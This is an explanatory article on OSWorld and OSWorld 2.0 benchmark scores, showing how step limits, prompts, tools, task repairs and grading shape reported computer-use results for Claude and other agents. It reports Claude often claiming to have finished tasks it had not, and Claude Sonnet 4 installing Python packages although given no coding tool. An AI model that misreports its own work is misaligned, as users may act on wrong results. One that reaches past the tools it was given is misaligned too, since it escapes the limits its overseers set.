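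The overall gain of 26 tasks is harder to attribute to chance. Under the same assumptions, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one comparison in 50. Office tasks account for 12 of the 26.

A single attempt per task also doesn't measure reliability, and Anthropic published no figures for repeated attempts on OSWorld. It did for TAU-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent and works through software tools instead of a screen. The upgraded model solved 69.2% of the retail cases in one attempt, and Anthropic also reported how often it solved the same case several times in a row.

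### More steps or a better prompt?

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude scored 22.0% "when afforded more steps to complete the task". According to the addendum, Anthropic had also "optimized the prompt", so the extra steps may not explain the whole gain.

Anthropic didn't report results for the old prompt with 50 steps or the new prompt with 15, which would have helped to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the step limit. It also didn't publish the prompts or say which tasks it used to improve the new one. If it used OSWorld's own tasks, the 22% score may be slightly higher than Claude would have achieved on unfamiliar tasks.

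The impossible tasks are one place where a prompt could make a large difference. An agent that answered FAIL to every task would pass 30 of 369, or 8.1%, which is more than the 7.7% or 7.8% that Anthropic gave for the next-best system. In the professional category, the same agent would pass 15 of 49 tasks, while Claude passed 12 with the 15-step limit.

Claude's computer tool had no FAIL action. Anthropic must have given the model another way to report an impossible task, or Claude would have had no chance on the 30 impossible tasks. If the new prompt explained how to report them better, the professional score would probably have risen the most proportionally, because almost a third of that category's tasks are impossible. That score did rise, from 12 tasks to 20, but Anthropic didn't report how many impossible tasks Claude recognized. GPT-4V had recognized only about one in six.

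The office results are better evidence that Claude completed more real work. Claude passed 12 more office tasks with the new settings, and only two office tasks are impossible, so at least ten of the gains must have come from tasks that Claude carried out.

### What counted as a step

Anthropic did not disclose how it counted steps. The addendum mentions raising the number of "interaction steps from the standard 15 up to 50", which suggests that Anthropic followed OSWorld's method. In the original tests, a step was one reply from the model, and the prompt allowed several lines of code in each reply, so an agent could click a field, type into it and press Return in a single step.

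Claude needed two tool calls for most clicks, one to move the pointer and one to press the button. If Anthropic counted every call as a step, Claude could have made at most seven of these clicks in 15 steps, or 25 in 50.

In the PDF task, the route above takes 14 calls with the 2024 tool: one for the opening screenshot, one for the keyboard shortcut, and two for each of the six clicks (one to move the pointer and one to click). If each call were a step, Claude could have finished with one step to spare, so a single missed click would have used up its allowed steps. If each reply were a step, Claude could have put each move and click in one reply and finished in about eight steps.

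Anthropic also did not say whether Claude had the bash and text-editor tools during the test. Its description of "only screenshot inputs" suggests that Claude didn't, since both tools return text. Claude's high score on operating-system tasks doesn't show whether it had the bash tool, because it could have typed commands into a terminal window on the screen, as GPT-4V did. The bash tool would probably have helped with many tasks, so a developer can't tell which combination of tools would reproduce the 14.9% score.

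The size of the screenshots is unknown too. OSWorld's default screen is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which is larger than Anthropic recommended sending to Claude. Xie and colleagues found that their screenshot-only agent did worse as they reduced the resolution, but they didn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The human score

The 72.36% comes from computer science students, who completed 267 of the 369 tasks. They had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before. Half the tasks took them less than about 112 seconds, but some took 15 minutes or more.

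The students had no 15-step limit, so comparing their score with Claude's first score isn't quite fair to Claude. But they also had to learn the programs as they went, and people who used GIMP or LibreOffice every day would probably have scored higher. On tasks that took more than three minutes, the students' success rate fell to 49.57%.

An agent can therefore match this score and still perform worse than an experienced user. Agent S3, a successor to Agent S, reached 72.6% by choosing among several attempts, according to its developers' page, *gui agents*.

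OSWorld also starts each task with the same window arrangement every time, which may make its scores a poor guide to performance on other desktops. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well, then moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with other programs. GPT-4V's success rate dropped by roughly 60% to 80%. Anthropic published no similar test of Claude.

### The demonstrations in the model card

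The addendum's two demonstrations, the café search and the supplier form, are weaker evidence than the benchmark because nobody graded them against a fixed rule. The café caption gives a minimum rating of 4.3, although the user asked for 4.5, so a café rated 4.4 would fit the caption but not the request.

The user also asked Claude to find one café within three miles, and the printed prompt doesn't ask it to save anything. If this had been an OSWorld task, a script could have checked the chosen café's rating and distance against the request. Readers of the addendum have only Anthropic's captions, which don't match the prompt.

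The supplier demonstration has a similar gap. The user asks Claude to fill in a form for the first company, submit it, check that it went through, and move on to the next. The captions end while Claude is filling in the first form. Anthropic calls this a completed "repetitive data entry task", but the captions don't describe a submission or any repetition.

Anthropic chose which recordings to publish and mentioned others in which Claude went wrong. The published recordings show that Claude could carry out such a sequence of actions at least once, but not how often it would succeed.

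### An independent test

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues ran their 20 tasks within weeks of the release. Claude's 16 successes included all of the workflows and games.

| Area | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 3 | 2 |
| Workflow | 4 | 4 |
| Office programs | 9 | 6 |
| Video games | 4 | 4 |

This 80% success rate is far above Claude's scores on OSWorld, but much of the difference comes from the tasks. In one of the workflows behind the 80% figure, Claude only had to download an online spreadsheet and open it in Excel, which took a few clicks. One of OSWorld's workflow tasks is to take the images out of documents that arrived by email, number them and upload them to Google Drive.

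For some tasks, the researchers also planned the steps. In the game Honkai: Star Rail, their instructions named each button in order, told Claude to press the plus button five times and described the icon for automatic battle. Claude still found everything on a crowded screen with few text labels. These runs are good evidence that Claude can click and follow instructions, but they don't test whether it could have worked out the steps itself.

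The researchers sometimes judged the results generously. One task was to download and install an app and report its size. Claude found the size and pressed "Install", then stopped when the App Store required the user to authenticate. Stopping there was sensible, and the researchers counted the task as a success, although a script that checked for the installed app would have marked it as a failure.

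The researchers also gave Claude credit for a turn in the card game Hearthstone in which it removed one of the opponent's pieces and then stopped. They thought it might have been able to do more that turn, but considered the main move a good one.

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues sorted the four failures into three types. In a planning error, the model chooses the wrong approach, as when Claude looked for Formula 1 under the account tab on the Fox Sports website. In an action error, the plan is right but the model carries it out badly, as when it selected the wrong cells in Excel. In a critic error, the model misjudges the result. The researchers put the half-changed résumé in this group, along with a PowerPoint list that Claude failed to number.

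The categories overlap, because in all three failures in office programs Claude made a bad selection and didn't notice. With better checking it might have recovered, as it did in another PowerPoint task after right-clicking on a text box instead of the slide's background. In that task, it saw that the menu lacked the option it needed and found the option under the Design tab.

Another outside result, the 27.9% that the *UI-TARS* researchers reported for Claude on AndroidWorld's phone tasks, is closer to Anthropic's own.

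Hu, Ouyang and colleagues found that Claude often assumed it had completed a task when it hadn't. They thought better prompts could fix some of these errors, but that agents might need a strict, built-in check of their own work. OSWorld's script gives a failed task zero whatever the agent says, but a user who asked for a budget total might believe Claude's report and use the wrong number.

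## How tools and step limits change a benchmark score

Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the current version of OSWorld in August 2026, almost six times the 14.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But the two models had different step limits and worked on different versions of the tasks, probably with different prompts. Anthropic had raised the 2024 model's own score from 14.9% to 22% by giving it more steps and a better prompt. A computer-use score depends on the tools, prompt, step limit and test environment as well as the model, so only part of the rise to 86.0% comes from better models.

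### What the official table records

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, runs other developers' agents itself and publishes the results in a table. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) is a copy of that table by a company that sells its own computer-use agent. The copy lists each agent's step limit. Three yes-or-no columns show whether the agent received the accessibility tree, whether it could run code as an action, and whether it made several attempts at a task and chose among them.

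Fable 5 has a "no" in all three columns. Only Intelligence-Indeed Agent ranks above it, and it scored 90.2% with coding actions. Two pairs of results, all with a 100-step limit, suggest how much such help adds to a score.

| Agent | Coding actions | Several attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | No | 72.1% |
| Pointer Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | 81.5% |
| Agent S3, using GPT-5 | Yes | No | 62.6% |
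| Agent S3, using GPT-5, choosing among ten attempts | Yes | Yes | 69.9% |

Pointer Agent is a separate program built around Claude, so its 9.4-point lead may come from other features as well as code. The second pair is a cleaner comparison, since Agent S3 kept the same underlying model and gained 7.3 points by trying each task ten times.

An agent marked "no" under coding actions may still have used code, because any agent with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal window. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages to build a spreadsheet, although the test program had given it no coding tool.

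### Tasks that hardly need the screen

Epoch AI also estimated how much of OSWorld an agent could complete without clicking. One researcher examined all 361 tasks in the usual set and judged whether each could be done with only a terminal, or whether scripts could replace much of the intended on-screen work. A second researcher checked a random sample, and the published percentages are based on how often the two agreed.

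About 15% of the tasks, roughly 54, needed only a terminal. In one, the user asks the agent to force-quit a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer from the command line. In another, the agent has to install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes one command.

Scripts could do much of the work in a further 30% of tasks, or about 108. In one, the user wants every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet filled with the value from the cell above. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but can then make the changes with a few lines of Python.

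An agent that completed all the terminal-only tasks and nothing else would score about 15%, the same as Claude at launch. Claude probably didn't get its score that way, since it passed tasks in all five categories, but readers can't tell from the total alone whether an agent is good at clicking or just knows Linux commands.

Epoch AI's figures show what is possible but don't measure how often agents do it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a much harder successor to the benchmark, provides some evidence of how often they do. Its agents received screenshots and acted through mouse and keyboard controls, yet terminal commands made up 24.7% of their actions, almost as many as clicks (27.4%). GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and files. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to those and 37% to the graphical interface.

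### What changed in July 2025

In July 2025, XLANG Lab replaced the original benchmark with a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. About ten people had spent roughly two months on some 300 problems reported by users, who included Anthropic and OpenAI. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes several kinds of repair:

- **Websites.** One task depended on an export button that speedtest.net had since removed. Other sites had begun to block automated visitors. XLANG Lab updated the checks, added proxy connections and moved some tasks to similar websites.
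- **Correct answers that failed.** One user wants double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, and XLANG Lab concluded that both should pass.
- **Possible tasks marked impossible.** The original task writers hadn't considered that an agent could change VS Code's background by installing an extension.
- **Faulty starting states.** Before one task, a script pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If LibreOffice was still loading, the cursor could end up in the wrong place before the agent had done anything.

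Because of the last problem, a score could depend on the speed of the tester's computer. XLANG Lab moved its testing to Amazon's cloud, where it could run up to 50 virtual machines at once, and made the setup scripts wait for programs to open. XLANG Lab said some testers had also changed the tasks to get higher scores, which made their results impossible to compare with anyone else's.

Most of these repairs turn failures into passes, so the October 2024 model would probably have scored higher on the new version. The size of the difference is unknown, because the oldest Claude model that the table lists as tested without extra tools is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But OpenAI's o3 scored only 9.1% on the new version with 15 steps, so the repairs didn't make the benchmark easy and can't explain most of the rise to 86.0%.

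The tasks kept changing after the repair. XLANG Lab wrote that it had mostly changed the checking scripts and edited instructions only when necessary. But Epoch AI counted changes to most of the instructions, and to another 10% after July. Many researchers still call the new version just "OSWorld", so a reader may need the date of the test to tell which tasks an agent attempted.

### Errors that remained

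Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks in the repaired version still had serious errors. Some checks were too strict. In one task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a noon pickup and return, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" in a spreadsheet, and the check is too lax because it accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

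Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 57 runs that OSWorld-Verified marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and people checked every disagreement and a sample of the rest. The researchers concluded that ten of the 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight, the agent had completed the task in a way the scoring script didn't accept. The other two came from broken tasks, one of which required the battery level from a virtual machine that had no battery data.

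With so few runs, the true share of failures caused by the benchmark could plausibly be between 10% and 29%. At 17.5%, the benchmark would have caused about nine of Fable 5's roughly 50 failures, though those failures may differ from the ones in the sample. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't say how many passes were undeserved.

### What extra steps buy

The official table lists several models at more than one step limit. In these results, none of the models used the accessibility tree, coding actions or multiple attempts.

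| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |

Raising the step limit from 15 to 50 added between 5 and 15 points. Raising it from 50 to 100 helped only Sonnet 4.5 and o3. The small declines for the other three are probably due to chance, since most of these scores come from a single run.

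Comparing scores from different step limits can reverse a ranking. Sonnet 4.5 is clearly better than Sonnet 4 at every limit, but its 15-step score is lower than Sonnet 4's 50-step score.

According to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, an agent that made no mistakes could complete most OSWorld tasks in fewer than ten clicks, keystrokes or text entries. Only 12% need more than 20. When an agent takes more steps than a task needs, most of the extra steps must therefore be for looking around, waiting or correcting mistakes.

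Testers also have to decide what counts as a step. *HybridCUA* counts every interaction with the environment, including waiting and the final action that ends the task. An agent that waits for slow programs would therefore get less done within the same limit than it would if waiting weren't counted.

### One model, two scores

In 2026 Anthropic's OSWorld-Verified score for Claude Opus 4.7 rose by 4.8 points, although the model hadn't changed. The score was 78.0% in the Opus 4.7 launch table, which Tabbit reproduces, and 82.8% in the Opus 4.8 announcement, as 9to5Mac reported.

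Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, reports that Anthropic had fixed a bug in its zoom tool that occurred when the model also used batched actions. It had also raised the maximum output per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000, which gave the model more room to reason before acting. Anthropic then retested its earlier models and found that it had been underreporting their scores. It didn't say how much each change contributed.

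The difference between 78.0% and 82.8% is about 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, which is 5.4 points above the original figure of 78.0%. LLM Stats lists this gain and notes that part of it came from the updated test program. Compared with the corrected figure of 82.8%, Opus 4.8 was only 0.6 points better, or about two tasks, so the updated test program accounts for almost nine-tenths of the apparent gain.

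Two testers can also get different scores for the same model. Jia and colleagues measured 40.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 with up to 50 steps, while the official table lists 43.9%.

The prompt can determine whether a model attempts a task. In one OSWorld task, the user complains that Chrome always opens on funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" A chatbot might explain how to change the setting, but OSWorld gives credit only for changing it. Epoch AI expects the tester's general prompt will usually push the model to act. A model with a vaguer prompt could fail the task despite knowing how to do it.

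### OSWorld 2.0 and batching

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 long workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original tasks. To submit an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and fill in an old-fashioned web form. A new email that changes the claim can arrive partway through. XLANG Lab hosts 31 imitation websites for these workflows, so changes to real sites can't break the tasks.

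The main tests allowed 500 steps. The model makes one tool call per step in the standard setting and can make several per step in the batched setting.

| Model and setting | Tool calls per task | Steps per task | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 481.8 | 103 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, standard | 190.5 | 190.5 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 597.1 | 160.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
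| Claude Opus 4.7, standard | 318.4 | 318.4 | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 149.8 | 95.2 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

With batching, Opus 4.8 made two and a half times as many tool calls as in the standard setting, in about half as many steps. It averaged 4.7 calls per step, so a 500-step limit would allow it more than 2,300 calls, compared with 500 in the standard setting.

Batching matters most when the step limit is low. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) also lists partial scores with a limit of 150 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with batching, and Opus 4.7 scored 20.3% without it. With a limit of 500 steps, they scored 49.5% and 49.1%. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps under the 500-step limit, so the lower limit must have cut many of its attempts short. A reader who saw only the 150-step scores would conclude that GPT-5.5 was more than twice as good.

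These tests are also expensive to repeat. At about $72 per task, one pass through the benchmark with Opus 4.8 costs around $7,800.

### Full and partial completion

Each OSWorld 2.0 task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which a script or, for some, an AI model checks at the end. The agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The partial score also gives credit for unfinished work:

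full completion = tasks with a perfect score / all tasks

partial score = sum of the task scores / all tasks

Suppose two agents attempt three tasks, each with ten equally weighted checkpoints.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expense claim | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Purchase order | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Video edit | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Full completion** | **33%** | **67%** |
| **Partial score** | **93%** | **67%** |

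Agent A did more of the work, but Agent B finished more tasks. Which is more useful depends on what A got wrong. A missing receipt might take a minute to add, but if A entered the wrong amount and submitted the claim, a person would have to find the mistake and undo it.

In the real tests, batching raised Opus 4.7's full-completion score by 4.3 points, or about five tasks, while its partial score stayed at 49%.

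A report should also state how many tasks a percentage is based on. Opus 4.8's 20.6% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 108, since 22 tasks would be 20.4% and 23 would be 21.3%. The score may be an average of several runs, or it may leave out a task that didn't run properly.

### Different tests under one name

Researchers have since changed the OSWorld 2.0 test in ways that affect its scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses the 8 August release, reports results for 82 of the 108 tasks, and counts one task whose setup didn't work as a failure. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) covers all 108 tasks from the June release but adds a way to run shell commands directly.

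*LongHorizon-Harness* also uses a different judge. XLANG Lab had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the checkpoints that a script couldn't check and answer agents' questions as the user. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the Qwen model that carried out the tasks also did both jobs. AI grading accounts for only about 12% of the total score, but a model could grade its own work too generously.

### Where scores stood in late 2026

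Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified in one run with a limit of 100 steps, in a result dated 1 August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% under the same conditions.

Both scores are above the human baseline of 72.36%, but Xie and colleagues measured that baseline on the original tasks in 2024. The students they tested faced ambiguous instructions and faulty checks that XLANG Lab later repaired, so people would probably score higher now. The comparison still supports the claim that the best agents can do most short tasks in common Linux programs.

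Opus 4.8 led OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, fully completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Yutori reported that by 3 September the best partial scores at 500 steps were 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. Yutori's list predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the record may be higher now.

Yutori's list doesn't include full-completion scores, which Epoch AI uses for its own chart of the benchmark. Fable 5.1's 77.9% can therefore be compared only with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not with its full-completion score of 20.6%. The list also doesn't show whether any of its top five models used batching.

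### What a report must state

The table lists what a reader needs to know before comparing the 2024 score with a later one, and shows how much of this is public for the two scores at the start of this section.

| What to state | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 14.9% | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version and tasks | Original OSWorld, apparently all 369 tasks | OSWorld-Verified, August 2026; number of tasks not in the table |
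| What the agent received | Screenshots only, size undisclosed | No accessibility tree; screenshot size not in the table |
| Tools | Unclear whether it had the bash and text-editor tools | No coding actions |
| Step limit and counting method | 15 steps, counting method undisclosed | 100 steps; use of batching not in the table |
| Prompt, reasoning effort and output limit | Prompt unpublished | Not in the table |
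| Attempts per task and number of runs | Apparently one attempt, one run | One attempt, one run |
| Scoring | Apparently full passes only | Success rate; treatment of partial credit not in the table |
| Machine, network and delays | Undisclosed | Not in the table |

Screenshot size belongs on the list because, as Anthropic warns, a badly scaled image makes the model's clicks miss.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 42.9% from October 2025 is a fairer comparison for the 2024 score than Fable 5's 86.0%. Like the 2024 model, Sonnet 4.5 had 15 steps and no accessibility tree, and the table records a single run. The comparison is still inexact because tasks were repaired after the 2024 test and the prompts are unknown. Removing those differences would require running the October 2024 model on the current tasks, which only Anthropic could do because it has retired the model.
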